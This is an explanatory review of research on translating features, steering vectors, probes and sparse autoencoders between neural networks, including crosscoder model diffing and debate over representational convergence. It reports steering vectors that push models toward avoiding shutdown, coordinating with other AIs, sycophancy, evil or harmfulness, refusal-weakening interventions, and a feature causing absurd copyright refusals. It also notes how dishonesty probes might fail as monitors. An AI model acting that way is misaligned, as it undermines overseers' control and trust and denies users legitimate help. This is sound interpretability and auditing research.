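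Puri and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. They used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B as their reference, with about 16,000 features that each have a written description. They fitted maps between these features and the activations of GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models on 500,000 pieces of text. To look for chess in Llama, for example, a researcher translates the SAE's chess feature into Llama's activation space and checks which neurons contribute most to the resulting direction. One of the top neurons responded to commentary on chess games.

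A larger test used 454 Llama neurons with reliable descriptions. The researchers generated texts about each neuron's concept and tried to find the neuron again through the map. The score is 1 if the right neuron always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Procrustes scored 0.97 and ordinary linear regression 0.03, against 0.015 for random guessing. Regression's score fell when they used more than 10,000 texts, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its poor result.

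The translated features also worked as steering vectors. When Puri and colleagues asked Llama for a joke and added the direction for London, it told one about a Londoner who brings a ladder to a party. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the usual share of texts about a concept and 100%. Procrustes closed 24% to 55% of the gap when they steered a single layer, and 85% when they steered several Llama layers at once. Linear regression closed only 7% with several layers. The scores measure only whether the concept appears, so they don't show whether steering made the text worse.

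### Moving steering vectors

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used least squares to move steering vectors for eleven concepts between three language models. For seven of the concepts, they asked two-choice questions and measured the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. These are some of the results with Llama 2 7B as the target.

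| Behaviour | No steering | Llama 2's own vector | Vector from Qwen2 7B | Vector from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 30% | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Accepting correction | 64% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Avoiding being shut down or changed | 34% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 75% | 73% | 73% | 74% |

The translated vectors did almost exactly as well as Llama 2's own, and where its own vector failed, so did the others. But the agreement is partly built in, because Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same example texts that defined the concept. The steering vectors here are average differences between positive and negative examples, so if W reproduces B's activations on those examples exactly, then

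W · average(aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = average(bᵢ⁺ − bᵢ⁻)

The right-hand side is B's steering vector. With few enough examples, W can produce it even if the two networks represent the concept quite differently. Anyone who has B's activations for the examples can also compute this vector without a map.

It is more informative to fit the map on one concept's examples and use it to transfer another concept's vector between models. Huang and colleagues report that this works too, and that vectors from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights can steer one with 7 billion. The second result is relevant to the hope of studying a concept in a weaker system and then finding it in a stronger one, although both models are small and from the same family.

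Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting a linear map between the vectors that two models use to score 100,000 possible next tokens, which doesn't require running any text. In most cases, steering vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights affected the 8-billion-weight model much as its own vectors did. The method needs a shared vocabulary, so it only works within a model family.

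Chen and colleagues had more mixed results when they steered Gemma models to answer in another language. None of their 163 prompts asked for a particular language. For some languages, the translated vector worked about as well as the target model's own, and for others it hardly worked at all, with few cases in between. Results tended to be better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

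### Safety directions for image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, went furthest in keeping the concept out of the map's training data. They computed a safety direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They then fitted the map from that model to an image generator on 27,000 harmless texts, so the generator processed no unsafe text until the final test. That test used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Two detectors, one for nudity and one for a broader range of disturbing content, classified the pictures as safe or unsafe.

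The table shows results for two generators, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source. FID measures how much a generator's pictures for harmless captions differ, as a set, from reference pictures, so lower is better.

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe | Flux1-Schnell: FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe | Z-Image-Turbo: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 29.2 | 30% | 31.7 |
| Random | 28% | 31.8 | 17% | 45.8 |
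| Computed in the generator | 9% | 35.3 | 9% | 42.1 |
| Translated by regression | 11% | 35.5 | 11% | 42.2 |
| Translated by rotation | 4% | 34.4 | 0.2% | 73.5 |

The regression is least squares with a penalty on large entries in W, and the rotation is found with the Procrustes method. With regression, the translated direction did nearly as well as one computed in the generator from unsafe examples, and it degraded the pictures by almost the same amount. This is good evidence that a map can translate a concept absent from its training data.

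The results for the rotation are harder to interpret. On Flux1-Schnell, it beat the generator's own direction on both measures. On Z-Image-Turbo, it removed almost all unsafe content but more than doubled the FID. Even a random direction nearly halved the unsafe share on that generator, so some of the improvement probably comes from damaging the pictures in general. A map can also change a vector's strength by making it too long or too short. Poppi and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the typical size of the two models' activations.

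The step from language to pictures is also smaller than it sounds, because the map connects two networks that process text. Poppi and colleagues added the direction to the image generator's text encoder, which processes the prompt. In Z-Image-Turbo, this encoder is itself a Qwen3 language model, and the image-making part only receives its output. The same is true of their experiment with a video generator, where the strongest setting left about 7% of videos unsafe.

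### Moving probes and autoencoders

Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m for eight classification tasks and applied them to translated activations from Pythia-160m. On average, the probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model. Of the uses of translation, reusing probes would save the most work in building a monitor for false statements, because nobody would have to collect labelled examples for the new model.

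Transferring an SAE from a smaller model to a larger one requires maps in both directions. The first map translates the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, where the smaller model's SAE is applied, and the second translates the result back. Because the maps are linear apart from a constant, these steps together amount to a new SAE for the larger model. This SAE did better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model.

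The translated SAE was more useful as a starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair, this took 30% to 50% less computation than starting from scratch to reach a high level of accuracy, including the computation needed to make the map. For small SAEs, making the map takes more computation than it saves. The features also changed direction less during training than those of an SAE with a random start. This could matter more than the saved computation, because SAEs with different random starts find different features, as Paulo and Belrose showed. A translated start might therefore help a labelled feature keep its meaning from one model to the next.

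Sudakov and colleagues tried a harder case, a probe that detects hallucinations. They trained it on one model's activations for trivia questions and applied it to another model's translated activations. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a hallucinated answer above a correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Map | Similar size | From larger to smaller | From smaller to larger |
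|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted layers | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |

Weighted layers did best, though only by a small margin when translating from larger models to smaller ones. The method in the last row matches features and layers by how little rearranging it takes to turn one set of activations into the other. It identified the right prompt only 3% to 4% of the time in the earlier test, far less often than the other two methods, yet its probe scores are close to theirs. A map that fails to reproduce the details of individual prompts may still preserve a broad signal, such as how difficult a question is.

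None of these scores is good enough for a dependable monitor, and a better map might not help catch a model's own errors. The map is trained to predict what the second model would compute for the same question. With a perfect map, the probe would therefore flag questions the second model is likely to get wrong, and the first model may get different ones wrong because the two don't know the same facts. A dishonesty probe could fail in the same way. If the first model is lying about a text, its translated activations might resemble those of the second model when it is only reading the text.

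### What gets lost

A linear map can miss some concepts when the target network is larger. If A has two neurons and B has three, the map can only place A's activations on a plane inside B's space, so it can't reach any concept that B represents outside that plane. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that maps worked worse from smaller layers to larger ones. This is a problem because the hope is to carry concepts from weaker systems to stronger ones.

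Other losses depend on the concept. Chen and colleagues sorted the features of a GPT-2 SAE by rewriting sentences to change their content but keep their structure. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." If a feature was active on every version, as one for the last comma in a list would be, they classed it as structural. They classed the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently from GPT-2 small to medium, but semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Honesty and harm would be semantic concepts, so a good average result is weak evidence that a map will preserve them.

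The map also depends on its training data. When the relation between two networks' activations isn't quite linear, minimising squared error tends to produce a linear map that works best on the inputs most common in that data. This may be why Chen and colleagues' steering vectors worked better for common languages.

A feature can also gain effects when it is translated into another network. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that suppressed an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The translated feature still suppressed a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also activated another. Someone who checked only for the expected effect would have missed the new one.

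### Harmful directions

Fitting W does not distinguish helpful directions from harmful ones. When Huang and colleagues transferred a vector for harmfulness between models, the share of harmful replies rose from at most 4% to at least 88%, about as high as with the models' own vectors. Researchers have also transferred interventions that weaken a model's refusals. Sudakov and colleagues recommend safety evaluations and access controls because their method could be misused. The method requires a model's internal activations, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights, but developers of closed models can use it on the models they own.

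## Training one set of features for several networks

Researchers can use a shared dictionary to describe several networks with one set of features, instead of describing each network separately and then matching features or fitting translation maps. Each network has its own encoder, which turns its activations into feature strengths, and its own decoder, which turns the strengths back into activations. All the networks use the same list of features, so feature 17 is meant to stand for the same thing in each.

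Suppose feature 17 is "dog" in two networks, A and B. Its direction is (1, 0) in A's decoder and (0, 1) in B's, and nobody has to match the two after training because they have the same number. A description of the feature written for A should also fit B, which could save a lot of work because a dictionary can have more than 100,000 features. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) sent about 500,000 queries to a language model in each experiment to describe features and score the descriptions.

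To train a shared dictionary, researchers need every network's activations for the same piece of text. If one model has a single token for "1989" and another has "198" and "9", Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter piece until both cover "1989", then pair the activations at the last token of each. This method aligned more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts from beginning to end.

### Crosscoders and universal SAEs

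Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the first of these dictionaries, the crosscoder, in 2024. The version that Jiralerspong and Bricken use averages the outputs of two encoders and keeps only the largest, about 200 out of 131,072 for each piece of text. Without the constants, it looks like this:

f = Top(½(E_A a + E_B b)), â = D_A f, b̂ = D_B f

Here a and b are the two networks' activations, the E's are encoders, the D's are decoders, and Top sets all but the largest entries to zero. Training lowers the total error ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖². Both decoders use the same f, so each feature has one strength for both networks. A researcher has to run both networks to calculate that strength.

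In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) pick one network at random for each batch of images, calculate the feature strengths from its activations alone, and use them to rebuild every network's activations. Over many batches, each network's encoder learns to produce strengths that work for every network's decoder.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained one set of features on three image networks. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with text, and the third network from labelled photographs. The shared features included colours, curves, animal haunches and faces in crowds. More widely shared features tended to be more important. To see what a feature represents in each network, they generated a picture for each network that activates the feature as strongly as possible. These pictures can differ even though the feature has the same number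 in every network.

### Selecting features for four language models

*SharedSAE*, from September 2026, describes a dictionary for four small language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models have between 1 and 2 billion weights, and each splits text into tokens differently. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 can be active at once.

Let a_m be the list of strengths from network m's encoder. During training, half of the selections use all four networks:

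S = the 128 largest entries of Σ_m a_m / ‖a_m‖

The other half use a single network u, chosen at random:

S = the 128 largest entries of a_u

Either way, all four networks use the features in S, but each keeps its own strengths for them.

Dividing by ‖a_m‖ corrects for the typical size of the activations, which differs about a thousandfold between these models. Suppose two features have strengths (0, 5) in one network and (400, 300) in another. The plain sum is (400, 305), so the first feature is selected over the second. After the division, the strengths are (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), which add up to (0.8, 1.6), so the second feature is selected instead. In an early experiment without the division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the selection, and Llama and OLMo for almost none.

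The loss has two main parts:

loss = average over m of E(x_m, x̂_m) + average over m ≠ n of E(x_n, x̂_{m→n})

E is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activations. In the first part, each network's decoder rebuilds the network's activations x_m from its own strengths. The second part is the cross-reconstruction loss. It takes network m's strengths, rescales them to the overall size of network n's, and puts them through n's decoder. A feature that meant "dog" in one network and "ship" in another would produce a large error here. (A further small term keeps features from falling out of use.)

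When the researchers removed the cross-reconstruction loss, each network's features described its own activations about as well as before. But one network's feature strengths then explained only 4% of the variance in another's activations, down from 60%. Numbering features the same way across networks is therefore of little use unless training also requires the features to be interchangeable.

With the full method, sharing a dictionary reduced accuracy only slightly. SAEs trained separately on each model explained 83.1% of the variance in its activations on average, while the shared dictionary, with features selected separately for each network, explained 80.3%. When the researchers put the shared dictionary's rebuilt activations back into the models, the models predicted the next token almost as well as with the separate SAEs. The shared dictionary did about a fifth worse on a stricter measure,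 which tracks how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens moved.

The dictionary also translated activations between networks better than a linear map. At an earlier stage of the dictionary's training, one network's feature strengths explained 73% of the variance in another's activations on average, against 61% for a map fitted by regression. The comparison somewhat favours the dictionary, because its scores use the size of the target network's own response to set the scale.

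### Features shared by construction

When features were selected separately for each network, the median correlation between the same feature's strengths in two networks was 0.785. For separately trained SAEs it was 0.428, even though the researchers paired each feature with its best match and let several features share a match. The 0.785 correlation is about as high as for two SAEs trained on the same network.

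Joint selection would have given a higher but less meaningful number. Suppose feature 17 must be either on for both networks or off for both, and is on for 4 texts out of 100. Its strengths on those four texts are 2, 4, 2 and 4 in network A and 2, 2, 4 and 4 in network B, which are uncorrelated. The correlation over all 100 texts is still 0.90, because the selection rule turns the feature on and off in both networks together. If the networks selected features separately, and B's activations turned feature 17 on for four different texts, the correlation would be −0.04.

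Something similar happened with SPARC, another shared dictionary from 2026, by Ali Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues. The table gives median correlations from the comparison in *SharedSAE*.

| Method | Joint selection | Each network selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| *SharedSAE* | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | not applicable | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 |

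The median correlation of zero makes SPARC look worse than it is. About a quarter of its features correlated well between Gemma and the other models, at 0.74 to 0.77, but the rest were rarely active and pulled the median down to zero. The comparison was also uneven, because SPARC had gone through the training data 8 times and the universal SAE 32 times, while the new dictionary had gone through it more than 50 times.

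Letting a network select features alone tests whether its activations contain enough information to tell when a feature should be on. As with a probe, the test doesn't show whether the network uses that information. This is a particular worry here because training rewarded the encoders for agreeing with each other.

Changing a feature's strength and watching the output gives better evidence of this, but the results were weaker. The researchers added the same feature to each model and listed the 30 tokens whose probability rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched features. That probably understates the agreement, because translations don't count as overlap. For example, a geology feature promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words for the same thing in Qwen.

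They also steered all four models with 12 features at roughly the strength at which they naturally occur. The share of texts that contained the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, and the texts remained about as coherent as before. Features for broad topics such as geology worked best. Features for single tokens, such as the names of months, didn't work at any strength, so a feature that detects a word in every network may not be able to make any of them produce it.

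### Reusing descriptions

To test whether a feature's description holds across networks, the researchers sampled 100 features. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and an automatic evaluation scored the descriptions for each network. The scores included clarity (how specific and unambiguous a description is) and faithfulness (whether changing the feature's strength has the effect the description suggests).

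They kept only descriptions with a clarity of 0.9 or higher in at least one network. With a single description per feature, 17% passed. When they wrote a description from each network's examples and took the clearest, 30% passed. The descriptions that passed had an average clarity across all four networks of 0.85 with the first method and 0.89 with the second, though these averages include the network where the description had already passed. Faithfulness was only about 0.2 with both methods.

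A clear description of a feature usually remained clear in the other networks, but most features didn't have a clear description. Only 4% to 10% of the descriptions for separately trained SAEs reached the same clarity in their own network, so sharing features between networks isn't the main reason.

In another test, the researchers chose 90 features, most of them because several networks used them and their strengths correlated well. They had each feature described four times, each time using examples from a different network. The four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the 90. Because the selection favoured features that already looked shared, this result doesn't show how many of the 32,768 features would get matching descriptions.

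They also searched for 13 kinds of concept that other researchers had found in language models, using eight pairs of contrasting texts for each. A feature had to respond in all four models, and most candidates failed. Even a feature that passes may not represent the value being sought. The texts about moral wrongdoing and the texts about distress led to the same passing feature, which responded to negative language in general, including "terrible" and "harsh".

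### Adding another network later

A dictionary would save much more work if it could also cover models released after it was trained. *SharedSAE* adds a new network by training only that network's encoder and decoder and freezing everything that belongs to the original networks, including the feature descriptions. The new network reads the same stored texts, and the original networks' joint selection determines which features should be on for each piece of text. Half the time, the new network's own feature strengths determine the selection instead, so that it can later work alone.

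The researchers tested this by training the dictionary on three of the four models and attaching the fourth, which took less than 50 minutes on one graphics processor. The attached model's features explained 97% to 98% as much variance as an SAE trained only on that model. The figure was also 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different internal design from the original four. It was 43% without the practice at selecting alone. The attached features did about 1% better than a separate SAE for a Llama model trained to follow instructions and for a Tencent model released after the dictionary was finished.

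They compared this with using a linear map to translate the new model's activations into Qwen3's, applying Qwen3's encoder, and translating back, an approach modelled on that of Puri and colleagues. For Gemma, a map fitted by regression gave 69%, compared with 98% for the trained encoder and decoder. A rotation did even worse, although Puri and colleagues had found it far better for locating neurons.

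A frozen dictionary has no feature for a concept that none of the original networks had, which limits its use for following concepts from weaker systems into stronger ones. Training may spread a new concept over several old features or leave it out, and explained variance would barely fall if a rare concept were lost. The new models in these experiments were about as small as the old ones, so they probably had few new concepts for the dictionary to miss. In a much more capable model, the new concepts might be exactly what researchers need to find.

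### Reserving features for differences

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two networks to find how they differ. Most earlier work compared a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to compare models with different designs and to find differences in behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

An ordinary crosscoder isn't well suited to this because it has a limited number of features, and a feature that describes a concept in both networks lowers the error for both. Suppose a shared concept would lower each network's error by 1, and a concept found only in A would lower A's error by 1.5. Training favours the shared concept because it lowers the total error by 2, even though the other concept would lower A's error more.

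Researchers then have to look for one-sided features after training, by comparing the lengths of a feature's two directions:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

R is 1 for a feature that belongs only to A, 0 for one that belongs only to B, and 0.5 for one that contributes equally to both. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average R of 0.89. Their directions in Qwen were typically about an eighth as long as in Llama, so even these features weren't exclusive to Llama.

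Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed this by reserving some features for each network. In their main experiments, 5% of the features belonged only to network A, 5% only to network B, and 90% to both. The decoder rebuilds each network's activations from that network's reserved features and the shared ones. A's reserved features have no direction in B, so they can't help rebuild B's activations, and concepts unique to A no longer compete with shared concepts for those features.

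To check this against a known answer, they made artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two imaginary networks. To imitate a difference in design, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second network's concepts. A feature counted as finding a concept if the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The version with reserved features found more of the one-sided concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. Both crosscoders learned one-sided concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved features. The version with reserved features also produced more false positives. Some reserved features represented concepts that both networks had, and others represented no concept at all. This isn't surprising, because training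 tends to put the reserved features to use even if the networks don't have enough differences to fill them.

### Scoring exclusivity

Real models don't come with a list of known concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They fitted a linear map between the two models, separately from the crosscoder, and used it to translate a feature's direction from the first model to the second. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, at ten strengths, on prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus, an Anthropic language model, rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5.

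exclusivity = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 means the effect didn't transfer at all. The researchers left out features that were inactive, hard to describe or without a clear effect in the first model. Among the rest, a score of 5 was more common for reserved features than for the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. The shared features of the two crosscoders had almost identical scores, as expected if only the reserved part had changed.

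But a high score can mean either that the second model lacks the concept or that the map failed to translate it. In one example, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. With the translated direction, Qwen repeated variations of "the user is the user". The feature received the top score, 5, although Qwen presumably knows what a floating island is. Other features with that score concerned hiking trails, severe winter weather and, on Qwen's side, the phrase "building material".

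### Moving a sycophancy vector

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on two pairs of models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they used 100 million matched activations from layers near the middle of the models, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations.

The reserved features are only informative if the shared ones really correspond. To test this on Llama and Qwen, they started with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, and looked at three: evil, hallucinating and sycophantic. They had found these in Llama without the crosscoder. To move one to Qwen, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

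v_B = Σ wᵢ dᵢ_B / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the cosine similarity between the persona vector and the feature's direction in Llama. They then rescaled the result to the original vector's length.

No single feature captured the sycophantic persona. The closest, for emotional first-person language associated with narcissism, had a similarity of only 0.38. The top ten also included features for sarcasm, greetings from AI assistants, formal business letters and marketing. Even so, the combined vector made Qwen flattering and excessively agreeable, much as the original did to Llama. With the hallucinating vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama bleak and nihilistic, and Qwen manipulative and predatory.

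This is fairly good evidence that the shared features carry over more than the concepts they were named for. But it rests on published examples of the models' answers, so we don't know how often the vectors worked. Qwen's version of evil also shows that a broad trait can transfer while its form changes.

### Political and copyright features

Jiralerspong and Bricken call one of Qwen's reserved features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature made it write something close to propaganda, and subtracting the feature made it give a more truthful answer. Llama had a reserved feature for American exceptionalism. Adding it turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority, while subtracting it had no effect they could interpret. They tested each feature on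 30 prompts, and neither had much effect in the other model.

The table shows how reliably such features turned up in different training runs on the same two models.

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved per model | 3% reserved | 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
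| Relations with Taiwan | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| China's foreign lending | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | not found | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |

The three runs in the last column differed only in their random seed, so a difference that doesn't appear in one run may still exist. The ordinary crosscoder found a version of the first feature, but 1,897 other features were more one-sided, so a researcher who checked only the thousand most one-sided features would have missed it.

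In the second pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they added it, the model refused to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because the recipe might be under copyright. When they subtracted it, the model stopped refusing to reproduce protected works, but it usually made up the text and became much less coherent. This feature is probably the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, because they hadn't known about this difference between the models, whereas earlier research had led them to look for the political features.

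The DeepSeek model had its own version of the CCP feature, but it is built on a Qwen3 model, so finding the feature there isn't independent confirmation.

### From a difference to a judgement

Most reserved features were much less interesting. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, over 4,000 for each model were active and had a usable description. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as possibly important, mostly for general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Many of these had a near-duplicate reserved for the other model. For example, both models had a supposedly exclusive feature for attempts to get around an AI's restrictions, and they refused harmful requests in similar ways.

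Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They recommend using the method for a first screening, then testing its findings separately. They accept the false positives because overlooking a dangerous difference would be worse than checking a harmless one. That seems reasonable for an audit, provided someone has time to check the findings.

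They also specify that "exclusive" applies to a representation and not to a concept. Llama can describe the Chinese government's positions accurately without having a direction that works like Qwen's. The description of Qwen's feature, which is based on the texts that activate it most, mentions human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists in China. But a model that was sharply critical of the government could have a feature with the same description. Only steering revealed that Qwen's feature pushes the model's answers towards the government's side.

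Even a well-tested difference doesn't show which model is better. The crosscoder treats the two networks symmetrically, and people supply labels like "propaganda" when they read the answers or write the scoring instructions. An auditor who wants open discussion of Tiananmen Square would conclude that Qwen needs correcting, while a Chinese censor could use the same result to argue that Llama does. Similarly, finding the copyright feature doesn't settle whether a model should refuse to quote song lyrics, which is a question about law and fairness.

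A flaw that both models share is even harder to find this way, because there is no reason to expect it among the reserved features. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken moved sycophancy from Llama to Qwen using only shared features, so a search for differences between the two models could easily miss it.

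## How much independently trained networks have in common

Jiralerspong and Bricken chose to have their crosscoders share 90% of their features between two models, so that figure doesn't measure how much independently trained networks have in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the boldest answer to that question in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data and for different tasks converge on one shared representation of reality as they become larger and more capable.

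The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and a caption about it would be two shadows of the dog. If the hypothesis is right, a concept found in one strong network should have a counterpart in every other strong network. In 2020, Wentworth worried about nearly the opposite, that the internal workings of a more powerful system might be too strange to match.

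### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks on a thousand photographs of places. Networks that did well on many visual tasks tended to resemble each other, while weaker networks varied more. The researchers then compared image networks with language models by giving the image networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image networks' arrangement of the pictures. But the similarity only reached about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences.

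"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations suit a network that has to do many tasks. A larger network can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks, which would stop them from using their extra capacity to diverge in complicated ways.

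They also work through an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. With enough data, the dot product of its activations approaches

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is how often the two occur together. If dogs and leads each appear in 5% of scenes, they would appear together in 0.25% of scenes by chance. If they actually do so in 2%, the ratio is 8 and its logarithm is about 2.1. If every scene has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these frequencies are the same for pictures and for text, so a network trained on either would learn the same similarities.

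Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that no image could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they expect networks trained on different kinds of input to converge only as far as those inputs share information. Human values, like that sentence, are harder to show in a picture than dogs are. The problem is smaller between two language models, because both can read the same sentence.

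### Two ways to measure similarity

Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest neighbours. For each input i, they list the k inputs with the most similar activations in network A, do the same in network B, and count how many inputs are on both lists:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The main alternative is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once. (Here "alignment" means similarity.) After subtracting each neuron's average, researchers make a table K of the dot products between every pair of inputs in A, and a table L for the same pairs in B. Then

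CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating one network's activations changes neither measure, and both work for networks with different numbers of neurons.

The measures can give very different results. Here are two imaginary networks with one neuron each.

| Input | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | 1 | 1 |
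| car | 10 | 20 |
| lorry | 11 | 21 |
| bread | 20 | 10 |
| cake | 21 | 11 |

Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. With one neuron, CKA is the square of Pearson's correlation. It is only 0.25 here because vehicles are closer to animals than food is in A, while food is closer in B. Huh and colleagues preferred to compare nearest neighbours partly because they doubted that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates matters. They had also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend.

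### Scores that arise by chance

Two unrelated networks score above zero on both measures by chance. For neighbours, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the chance level as k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours on each list and n is the number of inputs. This is the chance that an input on one network's list also appears on the other's. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, it is about 1%, however many neurons the networks have.

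The CKA score that two networks get by chance rises with the ratio of neurons (d) to inputs (n). In a layer with many more neurons than inputs, random activations for any two inputs are almost perpendicular. Each input resembles only itself in both networks, so their similarity tables look alike even though the networks have nothing in common. For independent random activations, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 neurons and 0.8 for 4,096. The neurons in real networks are correlated, which lowers the chance score, but it is still higher for wider networks.

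Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer in one network with every layer in the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the effects of width and depth could be mistaken for convergence.

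To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each picture is paired with a random caption. They then repeat the whole search over layers and record the highest score. After 200 or so shuffles, they find the threshold t that only 5% of the scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

A CKA of 0.85 falls to 0.25 if the threshold is 0.8, while a neighbour overlap of 0.16 falls only to 0.14 if the threshold is 0.02.

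They applied this to 204 pairs of image networks and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how closely each measure tracked the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

According to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, independently trained networks converge on which inputs they place close together, but probably not on how they arrange the inputs overall.

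If two networks have the same overall arrangement of concepts up to a rotation, researchers can fit that rotation on some concepts and use it to translate all the others. They can't count on this if the networks only agree about neighbours. In the table of six inputs, every input has the same neighbours in A and B, but no rotation or stretch turns A's activations into B's.

### Whether global convergence has disappeared

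Shi, Han and colleagues replied in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), that the correction itself can remove the trend. Suppose two networks genuinely resemble each other at layer 10, with a CKA of 0.5 and a chance threshold of 0.1. At layer 30, the activations are spread over more dimensions, and the chance threshold is 0.45. Correcting the score at layer 10 alone gives 0.44. Correcting the maximum over both layers uses a threshold of at least 0.45, which leaves 0.09 or less. If larger models have more layers like layer 30, the correction lowers their scores more, even if their real similarity has grown.

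For the first generation of Llama models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's activations alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the model or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction. So losing the trend isn't good evidence against global convergence, though keeping it isn't strong evidence for convergence either. Searching over layers without a correction would still inflate the scores.

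*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed both the scale and the type of measurement by comparing local neighbours with global distances. To separate these changes, the paper connects all the inputs in each network into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the connections that two networks share. This measures which inputs are related across the whole data set, but ignores the distances between them. The overlap between trees remained after the correction and generally rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did.

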